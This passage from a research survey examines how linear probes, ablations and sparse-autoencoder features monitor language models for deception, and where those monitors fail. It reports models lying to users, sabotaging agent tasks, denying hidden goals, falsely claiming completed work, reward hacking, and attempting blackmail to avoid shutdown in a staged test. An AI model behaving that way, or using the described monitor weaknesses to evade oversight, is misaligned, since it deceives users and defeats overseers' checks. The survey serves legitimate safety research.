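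Selectivity is also flawed, because accuracy on a control task depends partly on the model's representations and not only on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights.

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using versions of the task in which a given linguistic property made no difference to the right answer. Probes could still recover the property, sometimes with about 80% accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from a model's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. The model did not necessarily use the properties that probes could read well.

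### A truth probe that may not read the truth

A probe can also be accurate and linear but labeled with the wrong concept. Some researchers have proposed probes that read the truth from a model's activations, so that a monitor can compare it with the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training data can make such a probe score below chance on a deceptive model, so a below-chance score does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

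The experiments use a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The scores in this table are invented, and come from a single probe trained only on conversations with allies:

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
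| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the ally rows, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so training a "truth probe" and a "prescribed answer probe" on these rows uses identical data and produces identical probes. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The labels differ only in the rival rows, where this probe ranks the prescribed answers correctly but the true bits in the wrong order.

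Its AUROC on rivals is therefore 0 as a truth probe and 1 as a prescribed answer probe. The two always add up to one. As a truth probe, its AUROC is the chance that a random trial with a true bit of 1 outscores a random trial with a true bit of 0. Switching to the prescribed answer swaps the two groups of rival trials and leaves the scores alone, so every pair that counted as right now counts as wrong:

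$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. Each trial used a fresh code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so that a probe couldn't infer the true bit from the letter the model was about to output. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the true bit. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

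Training on allies doesn't always produce a probe that follows the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu fitted two probes under different system prompts. When tested under one of those prompts, both probes were perfect with allies, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Validating them only on honest conversations would have given no basis for choosing between them.

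The experiment supports only a claim about decoding. The prompt states the bit, so the better probe may be reading a stored copy that plays no part in the answer. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe could recover it only from deeper layers, which suggests that the probe wasn't just reading a word copied from the prompt. But none of the models in that version of the experiment reliably deceived rivals.

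Jayabahu also tested whether the models used this information by adding the probes' directions to the activations. In the Gemma model that always lied, the direction that identified the truth perfectly made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that was only instructed to lie, varying the strength of that direction moved the share of truthful answers between 0.37 and 0.52 on trials where the bit was 1. The direction trained on allies, which identified the truth less accurately, moved it between 0.16 and 0.93. Even this larger effect is ambiguous, because adding the same direction on every trial could simply favour the answer "1".

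Training the monitor on deceptive cases as well removes the ambiguity between the truth and the prescribed answer, but it requires labelled examples of deception. If nobody has yet caught the model lying, the monitor's builder may have no such examples.

### Removing a concept

Ablation tests for use by deleting a direction $w$ from the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

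Suppose a probe has direction $w = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and the model's activation is $h = (2,\ 1,\ -1)$. The probe's score, $w \cdot h$, is 2. Subtracting $2w$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6,\ -1)$, whose score is 0. If the model behaves differently after this change, something along $w$ was affecting its behavior.

In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring how necessary a component is by the share of the behaviour that disappears when the component is ablated. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests before the ablation and 9% after it, the necessity score is $1 - 0.09/0.90 = 0.9$. They also recommend measuring specificity, the share of the ablation's total effect that falls on the behaviour in question. Here the ablation cuts the refusal rate by 0.81. If it also cut arithmetic scores by 0.27, specificity would be $0.81/(0.81+0.27) =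 0.75$.

A null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Suppose a later layer takes the larger of two copies of the same signal, both equal to 1. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. Barez and colleagues point out that such redundancy is common, which is one reason researchers rarely find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

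A positive result can also mislead if the edit removes more than it should. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that an older method, which deletes one direction after another, damaged performance on the main task less than random deletions did in two of three cases. The drop in performance in those cases was therefore not evidence that the model needed the property. The two newer, more precise methods in the title passed this check, and the model also recovered better after them when the researchers explicitly gave it back the missing information.

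### Adding a concept

Steering, which adds a direction instead of removing one, can reveal quite specific uses. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When they added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The researchers had written the reply themselves, so the vector can't have caused it and must have affected the model's later judgement of whether the word was intentional.

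Steering shows what a direction can do, which may differ from what it does without intervention. Strong steering may create an activation that no ordinary text would produce. Researchers can reduce this problem by patching, which copies in the value from another real input, as many binding experiments do. They still have to choose a layer and a token position, and a concept that matters at one position may have no effect at another.

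### Tracing what a concept feeds

Neither method by itself shows the route from a concept to the output. Attribution graphs are an attempt to draw it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a stand-in for the parts of a model that process each token position separately. The stand-in does the same job with features that people can often interpret. For one prompt at a time, the researchers correct its errors and hold the model's attention fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

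$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how strongly feature $s$ is active, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$. The input to $t$ is the sum of the incoming effects. If "harmful request" is active at 2 and has a weight of 0.5 to "refuse", it contributes 1.0. If "fiction" is active at 1 with a weight of −0.4, it contributes −0.4, and "refuse" receives 0.6. Such a graph is evidence about purpose because it shows which later features a concept affects.

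The graphs describe the stand-in model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked them against the real one. They removed features and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an edit but much worse many layers later.

Holding attention fixed seriously limits what the graphs can show about binding. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The graph for a multiple-choice question likewise left out the step in which the model matched the right year to its letter. Ameisen and colleagues mention binding IDs as one possible mechanism. A graph might show that "deceive"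 influenced an answer but leave out how the model had linked it to the contractor. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention to the graphs. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace why attention heads attend where they do without using a stand-in for the model.

The stand-in also does worst on unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals, almost everything the graph showed on the request was unexplained error, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graph also normally omits inactive features, so if a model helps with a crime because something suppressed its refusal features, those features won't appear.

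### The test-awareness ablation

The staged blackmail scenario shows what an ablation can and can't establish about an open safety question. Words like "fake" and "fictional" had appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-lens list, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it had recognised a test.

They used six versions of the scenario and collected the words that reached the top 20 of the list at any layer and position. From these they picked 28 words and word fragments that clearly indicated something artificial, including "scenario", "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark". They removed the directions for all 28 at every token position, in the layers where the lens gives meaningful readings, and ran each version 30 times with and without the edit.

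| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Without the edit, the model's reasoning usually began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". With the edit, its reasoning treated the shutdown as real, and in a few runs concluded that blackmail was its only option. In the large majority of runs, the model still declined, giving reasons such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". The researchers conclude that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour but was not the only cause.

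The difference is unlikely to be luck. If the edit had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would occur in edited runs about once in 10,000 times. It is less certain what the edit removed. The edited runs were compared with unedited runs, which doesn't rule out that deleting 28 directions everywhere impaired the model's judgement in some general way. Deleting 28 unrelated words would help to rule that out, as would checking other behaviour. Statements about testing fell sharply, which suggests that the edit did affect what it was meant to.

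But ablation can't distinguish between uses of a word any better than a monitor can. "Fake" and "sham" can mark a staged scenario or a dishonest act, and deleting their directions removes both meanings, so some of the 13 attempts could have come from a weaker sense that blackmail is dishonest. The experiment also doesn't show whether "leverage" and "blackmail" in the unedited runs contributed to a plan that the model abandoned or to the reasoning that led it to decline, though either might have happened.

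### Why an effect does not settle the purpose

Imagine two models whose activations contain the concept of fraud. The first is asked to forge an invoice, and the concept triggers a refusal. The second is already forging one, and uses the concept to choose details that an auditor would overlook. Removing the concept makes the first model start to help and the second produce a clumsier forgery. A test of whether a model uses the concept would therefore be positive for both, even though they use it for different purposes.

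An alarm that required a concept to be both active and causally effective would still go off on well-behaved models, because a harm feature can cause a refusal, which is what developers would want. Harm and refusal have separate directions, so the harm feature alone does not guarantee a refusal. Acting on such an alarm could do damage. In the blackmail scenario, an operator who saw "fake", took it for a sign of dishonesty and suppressed it would have increased the number of blackmail attempts.

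Monitoring requires identifying which later computations use a concept. The concept's "purpose" here means its causal role described in more detail, so identifying it doesn't require a theory of machine intentions. Researchers can ablate the concept and measure the effects on refusals, concealment and ordinary work separately. They can also use path patching, which changes a signal along only one route between two components. If changing a fraud signal only on its way to the refusal features removes the refusal, then the refusal depended on that route.

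Tracing how a model uses a concept has limits. One concept can feed several computations at once, as when a model uses "leverage" both to identify an option and to reject it. The later features need interpreting too, and a label such as "refuse" can be as misleading as "fraud". Each step needs interpretation until the trace reaches something observable, such as a refusal or a sent email. Path patching also takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible routes, so an operator would have to do most of it in advance and hope that the routes are the same in deployment.

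### When a correlation is enough

A probe can still be a useful alarm without explaining the model's behaviour, just as a falling barometer can warn sailors of a storm without causing it. Barez and colleagues make this point about an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a hidden trigger. The model behaved normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously if it gave 2024. The probe's direction was the difference between activations for answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

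The warning is useful even if nobody knows whether the model uses that direction. But this was a favourable case. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that activations for the two kinds of prompt differed so much that many directions would have separated them. Activations may not separate as cleanly when a model reads about fraud in one conversation and commits it in the next.

The reply holds when the correlation survives in the cases where the alarm matters. The test data must include harmless conversations with the same concepts, and deceptive ones in which the intended label and its obvious rivals disagree. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes correlated perfectly with the truth until a rival appeared. The correlation must also survive further training, which can remove a signal the model never needed while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. A signal that the behaviour depends on is harder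 to remove without also removing the behaviour, unless the model has a backup.

Whether detecting a concept is enough also depends on what follows the alarm. If an alarm only sends a conversation to a stronger reviewer, flagging a few refusals and crime novels by mistake does little harm. Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for early detection and triage, but not for judging a model's alignment or safety. An operator who blocks a user, shuts down an agent or reports that a model intended to deceive is assuming something about the concept's purpose, and a correlation measured on other conversations is weak evidence for that assumption.

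## What deception monitors catch and miss

Deception probes show how well a monitor can work when it relies on a correlation, because researchers have tested them on many kinds of lies and, less often, on harmless text about lying. Much of this work starts from two linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*.

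In the first training set described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then write the start of the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the", and train the probe to identify from the activations which system prompt the model received. The reply is the same in both cases. They also exclude the last five tokens of each fact, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The second training set gives the model a character with a reason to lie, such as an athlete hiding an injury from a coach.

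The tests were much more realistic. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe trained on instructions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) classifies the insider trading as spontaneous deception. A direction found with facts about whales transferred to concealed insider trading, so the probe had learned more than the subject matter of its training texts.

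The same probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues attribute these false positives to spurious correlations and errors in combining token scores. According to Gupta and colleagues, the probes' creators acknowledge that the probes can detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

### Actors, translators and medieval peasants

Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on harmless tasks that look like deception. In some, the model makes false statements openly, as sarcasm or in a game of "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it has to paraphrase or translate a lie from the role-playing set, or recite it as an actor. Every alarm on these tasks counts as a false positive.

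| Harmless task | Probe trained on instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong-answers game, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing, translating | Below 36% | Below 36% |

The low rates for paraphrasing and translating suggest that the probes don't fire on every text that contains a lie. But the sample replies to those requests also contain honest remarks, such as an introduction to the paraphrase, while the sample recital contains only the lie. The score is an average over tokens, so the honest remarks may have lowered it.

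The sample replies also suggest a different reading of the personas. The alien correctly calls Russia the largest country, while the peasant falsely claims that the human eye can see evil spirits. A probe that responds to false statements would treat these replies differently, even though neither character is deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that developers present some of eight earlier probes as deception probes, although they are effectively trained as lie detectors. Flagging a sarcastic answer is arguably correct for a detector of false statements but wrong for a detector of deception.

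Gupta and colleagues caution that their results cover only two probes on one model. The stress tests still count against those probes, because sarcasm and acting are ordinary uses of a chatbot.

### One probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether better instructions would produce a better probe. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT and used ten test sets of honest and deceptive replies that the model had generated. The default honest and deceptive instructions gave a mean AUROC of only 0.689. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 more pairs of instructions, 16 of which target types of deception from a published taxonomy, such as white lies, concealment and forgery.

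| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | |
| The one probe that did best on separate validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best type-specific probe for each test set | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The largest gain came on questions where the model knew the answer but was under pressure to lie. The default probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

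The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each test set after seeing the results. The highest of 16 scores will look good even if the probes differ only by luck. To test for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on one half of a test set and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random choice, so luck doesn't explain all of the gain. They also generated new test data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the default in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8.

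Probes trained directly on each test set did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contained the information needed to separate honest from deceptive replies, but probes trained on simple facts often failed to detect it.

### Intent or instruction

Natarajan and colleagues go further and conclude that pairs of instructions capture the intent to deceive rather than particular content. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions explained 71.0%. They argue that the probes must be detecting intent, because the instructions supply the intent and the facts supply the content.

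This doesn't follow, because how much variance a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers varied it. The facts were all short statements, while the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery. The training labels also record only which instruction the model received. The model never chose to lie in the training examples, because the researchers wrote its replies. A probe that detects whether the system prompt contains an instruction to deceive would fit those labels perfectly, whether or not the model intended to comply.

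Jayabahu tested this possibility by inserting replies that stated no answer at all, so that none of them could be a lie. The probes still separated the two instructions. Jayabahu also gives a formula for how often the label "told to deceive" agrees with "lied", if both instructions are equally common:

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of replies in which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75$. A probe that detects the instruction perfectly would then misclassify a quarter of the replies.

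One of the examples in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* looks like such an error. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. Asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, it answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to the request for concealment, which was present whether or not the model complied. The model's stance toward that request was refusal. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies classified the answer correctly.

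The insider trading result is the best counterevidence. The probe detected concealment even though nobody had instructed the model to conceal anything, so these probes can't only be detecting the instruction.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Testing lies a model was told to tell separately from lies it told unprompted shows more clearly how much instructions inflate a probe's score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its detector reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, with both kinds of lie pooled. When the researchers split them, the detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones. The unusual situations in which spontaneous lies occur don't fully explain this gap, since the researchers also compared each deceptive reply with a truthful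 reply to the same prompt.

The spontaneous lies were milder, however, and misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing. In one example about a donation shipment, the reply labelled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the two scores differed by less than 0.01. The detector may have relied on the instruction, or the spontaneous cases may have contained little deception to detect.

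Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a kind of lie on which probes do much worse than guessing. They asked Mistral-Small-3.1-24B whether it knew how to carry out hazardous tasks, and it sometimes denied knowledge that it had. A linear probe trained on other lies scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another, which means it nearly always ranked honest admissions as more deceptive than false denials. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to simple fabrications.

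There may be a more mundane reason. An honest answer here admits to dangerous knowledge, while the lie sounds like a polite refusal. A probe that partly tracks wrongdoing would rank them in exactly this wrong order. Either way, the information was available, because probes trained on the denials themselves reached 0.94 to 0.95. (Jayabahu's game had already shown that a score below chance doesn't mean that a model has stopped representing the truth.)

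### Features labelled "deception"

Sparse autoencoder features seem to avoid the shortage of good training examples, since a feature already labelled "deception" can be used without collecting lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such features on a game of hidden roles. The model is given an invented transcript in which it is a secret leader and the other players ask it to reveal its side. It can admit the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

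The researchers then checked several labelled features in a Gemma model. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they also turned deception-related features up and down, more than 100 across their experiments, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so the method could remove a topic.

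The labels suggest why these features failed. A feature for misinformation in the news was presumably labelled from texts *about* misinformation, and there is no reason to expect it to be active when a model itself lies. Even the secrecy feature is hard to interpret, because the game is about secret roles. Testing whether it tracks lying would require honest answers from the same game for comparison. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary.

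A label can also raise a false alarm. In one of the J-lens audits in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without telling the user. The lens showed "hiding" before the wrong output arrived, when the model had nothing to hide yet. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. In a similar case, "fake" appeared when another model recognised a prompt injection.

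Training a classifier on all the features, whatever their labels, avoids this problem but doesn't seem to improve detection. Moustafa and colleagues compared 131,072 SAE features with the full activations at the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. The first two columns of AUROCs below are for a linear probe trained on separate lies, and the last two are for a probe trained on the same kind of lie as in the test.

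| Lie | Separate lies: full activations | Separate lies: SAE | Same lies: full activations | Same lies: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About being human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| About knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| On hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| About having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The first two columns are weak evidence about sparse autoencoders, because both methods mostly score near or below chance. The last two are better evidence, and they show that the autoencoder keeps nearly all the information that separates these lies from honest answers but doesn't make them easier to separate.

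DeLeeuw and colleagues had a more hopeful result with unlabelled features. The overall pattern of these features separated replies that carried out an insider trade from refusals. But the features that differed most included ones for securities regulation and trade execution code. A reply that makes a trade naturally contains more of both, so the pattern may show only what the reply was about.

### Deception words in a model trained to cheat

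Counting words in the J-lens's output is another way to look for deception without training a probe. Anthropic's researchers tried this on the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for which the lens showed "fake" and "trick" on an ordinary request. They compared four stages of its training on 40 ordinary coding prompts. In half of them the user simply wanted a function, and in the other half the prompt included a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the lens's top ten words at the start of each reply.

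The version with only ordinary training had essentially none of these words. They were already frequent after the model was trained on documents describing the cheats, before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. If the words reflected only the content of those documents, an alarm at this stage would be false. But training on documents can also change how a model behaves, so the model may already have been somewhat inclined to cheat. Measuring how often it cheated at this stage would help distinguish these explanations.

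Other details don't settle the matter either. The words didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding, which fits a disposition to cheat on code but also fits knowledge from documents about code. They appeared most often when the researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. The researchers suggest this may be because the disposition is tied to the model's identity. The count rose during reinforcement learning and fell after safety training, which is harder to explain by knowledge alone, since neither stage was meant to teach or erase facts about cheating. The count probably reflects both knowledge and disposition. A good comparison would be a model trained on documents that describe the same cheats and condemn them, because it would have the knowledge but ideally not the disposition.

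A second model in the same study had learned to exploit biases in the systems that graded its answers, and to hide that it did so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens output even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Its training had both taught it about the biases and rewarded it for exploiting them, so here too the words could reflect either knowledge of the biases or an intent to exploit them.

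### Better probes for false statements

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. This definition excludes true but misleading statements, but it gives the training data much clearer labels. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. About three quarters add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, and the model replies yes or no.

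| First answer | Reply to the question | Label of the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | Honest |

To learn these labels, a probe has to combine the presence of a lie in the conversation with the word "yes" or "no". Detecting a lie isn't enough, because the last row contains one and counts as honest, and the word alone isn't enough either. The labels deal directly with the problem of confessions, because the probe has to distinguish a lie that the model is telling from one that it is admitting.

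The main tests used agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each tool call, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The probes' advantage was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. Across the nine models, every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

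Topic can't easily explain another result. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two models, fine-tuned to have different hidden goals, about the same goal. Both denied having it, one truthfully and one falsely, and a probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Because these were two different networks, the probe might in principle have detected some other effect of the fine-tuning. A further test avoided this problem by comparing each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others.

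That second test has the opposite weakness. The model's own goal is also the one it has seen in training, so familiarity alone might produce a different score. One of the eight models allows a check on this, because it had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. If the probe responded only to familiarity, it should have flagged more of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users in some sense believes that it has no hidden goal.

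The probes' advantage over asking the model whether it had been truthful is less clear. Across the eight models, a score based on each model's probabilities of answering yes or no had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Some of the apparent variety among lies, which counts against a universal probe, may come from a shortage of data. Moustafa and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples and found that mixing types of lie never gave the best result. Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 facts at a time. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw performance on sabotage still improving at 153,000 examples, although their probes avoid the omissions and half-truths that gave other detectors trouble.

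### Two catches and a thousand false alarms

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, as *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, under pressure that might lead them to misreport what they had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. A language model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions, and judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's.

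The researchers trained a probe for false reports and tested it on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. Its AUROC was 0.979. This is how many of the deceptive runs it caught at three thresholds:

| False-positive rate on neutral turns | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The 18.9% comes from 7 of 37 runs, so the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 34%.

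Deception should be much rarer in ordinary use than in a test designed to provoke it. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are deceptive, and treat the 1% for now as the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm. The monitor then catches $10 \times 0.189 \approx 2$ deceptive runs and raises $99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000$ false alarms. Only about one alarm in 500 is real. The result depends heavily on how common deception is:

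| Deceptive runs per 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 189 | 990 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1,890 | 900 | 68% |

In the first row, catching more of the deceptive runs barely helps, because a monitor that caught all ten would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000, which is too low to measure in a test with 295 harmless runs.

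The figure of 1,000 is also too low, because Zhang and colleagues set the 1% false-alarm rate per neutral turn, and their runs average 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$ of harmless runs would raise at least one alarm, or about 15,000 runs. Errors within a run probably cluster, so the true number should be between 1,000 and 15,000.

Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini's finished transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. GLM-4.7-Flash was processing a record of deception, not deceiving anyone itself. Its activations could reveal that a report was false because the transcript contained both the report and the record it contradicted. This is closer to recognizing deception than to carrying it out. The probe is useful for checking transcripts with little compute, but its AUROC is no evidence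 that a monitor can detect a model's own decision to deceive.

### Which harmless cases count

The probes in *Telling FIBS* provide the strongest evidence that trained monitors can track more than topic. The paper's sabotage tests also count an agent's steps before the sabotage begins as harmless. The agent already has its secret instructions at that point, so a probe that reacted only to the instructions would fail. Natarajan and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind. They trained seven control probes on harmless behaviour such as joking, role-play and honest ignorance, and the scores of these probes clustered separately from those of the deception probes.

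Yet these tests provide little evidence about how monitors handle harmless discussion of deception. The sabotage experiments compared sabotage with ordinary work, not with an agent investigating someone else's sabotage. Natarajan and colleagues found that their default probe flagged many innocent examples of fiction. They also cite an earlier finding that a similar classifier mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Of these studies, only the stress tests by Gupta and colleagues used sarcasm, recitals and translated lies as the harmless examples, and they produced by far the highest false-positive rates.

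Such cases can cause most of a monitor's false alarms even if they are uncommon. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 harmless conversations involve sarcasm, acting or fiction, and that a monitor flags 90% of those but only 1% of the rest. It would raise 1,800 false alarms on the 2,000 unusual conversations and 980 on the other 98,000, for a total of 2,780. An operator who had measured the false-positive rate only on ordinary conversations would have expected 1,000.

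## How a monitor could tell mention from use

An operator whose monitor flags actors and translators can raise the threshold, but the monitor then misses more real deception. To do better, the monitor needs information that a concept score leaves out. Operators can try to supply it by improving the training examples, adding detectors, questioning the model, using a second model to describe activations in sentences, or running a slower review of the whole transcript.

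### A grid for "deceive"

Training and test examples can hold the concept fixed and vary only its role. Suppose a model that is handling a late delivery writes one of these sentences in its private notes, and the monitor should raise an alarm only for the model's own deception:

| Role of the concept | Sentence | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed | The user asks what it means to deceive the client about the delivery date. | No |
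| Suspected in the user | The user is going to deceive the client about the delivery date. | No |
| Refused | I am not going to deceive the client about the delivery date. | No |
| Planned by the model | I am going to deceive the client about the delivery date. | Yes |

The last seven words are the same in every row. A monitor that responds only to "deceive" gives all four sentences similar scores, so its AUROC within the grid is 0.5.

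The same monitor can look excellent on a broader test. If a share $q$ of the harmless test cases comes from the grid and the rest are ordinary conversations, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{grid}}$$

With 970 ordinary conversations, all of which score below the planned deceptions, and 30 harmless cases from the grid, the overall AUROC is $0.97 \times 1 + 0.03 \times 0.5 = 0.985$. If half the harmless cases came from the grid, it would be 0.75.

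An average over the grid can also hide what the monitor is missing. These are the AUROCs of three idealised monitors when each harmless row is compared with the planned deception separately:

| The monitor responds to | Discussed | Suspected in the user | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceive" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Deceive" and the first person | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Deceive" and a settled plan, whoever has it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

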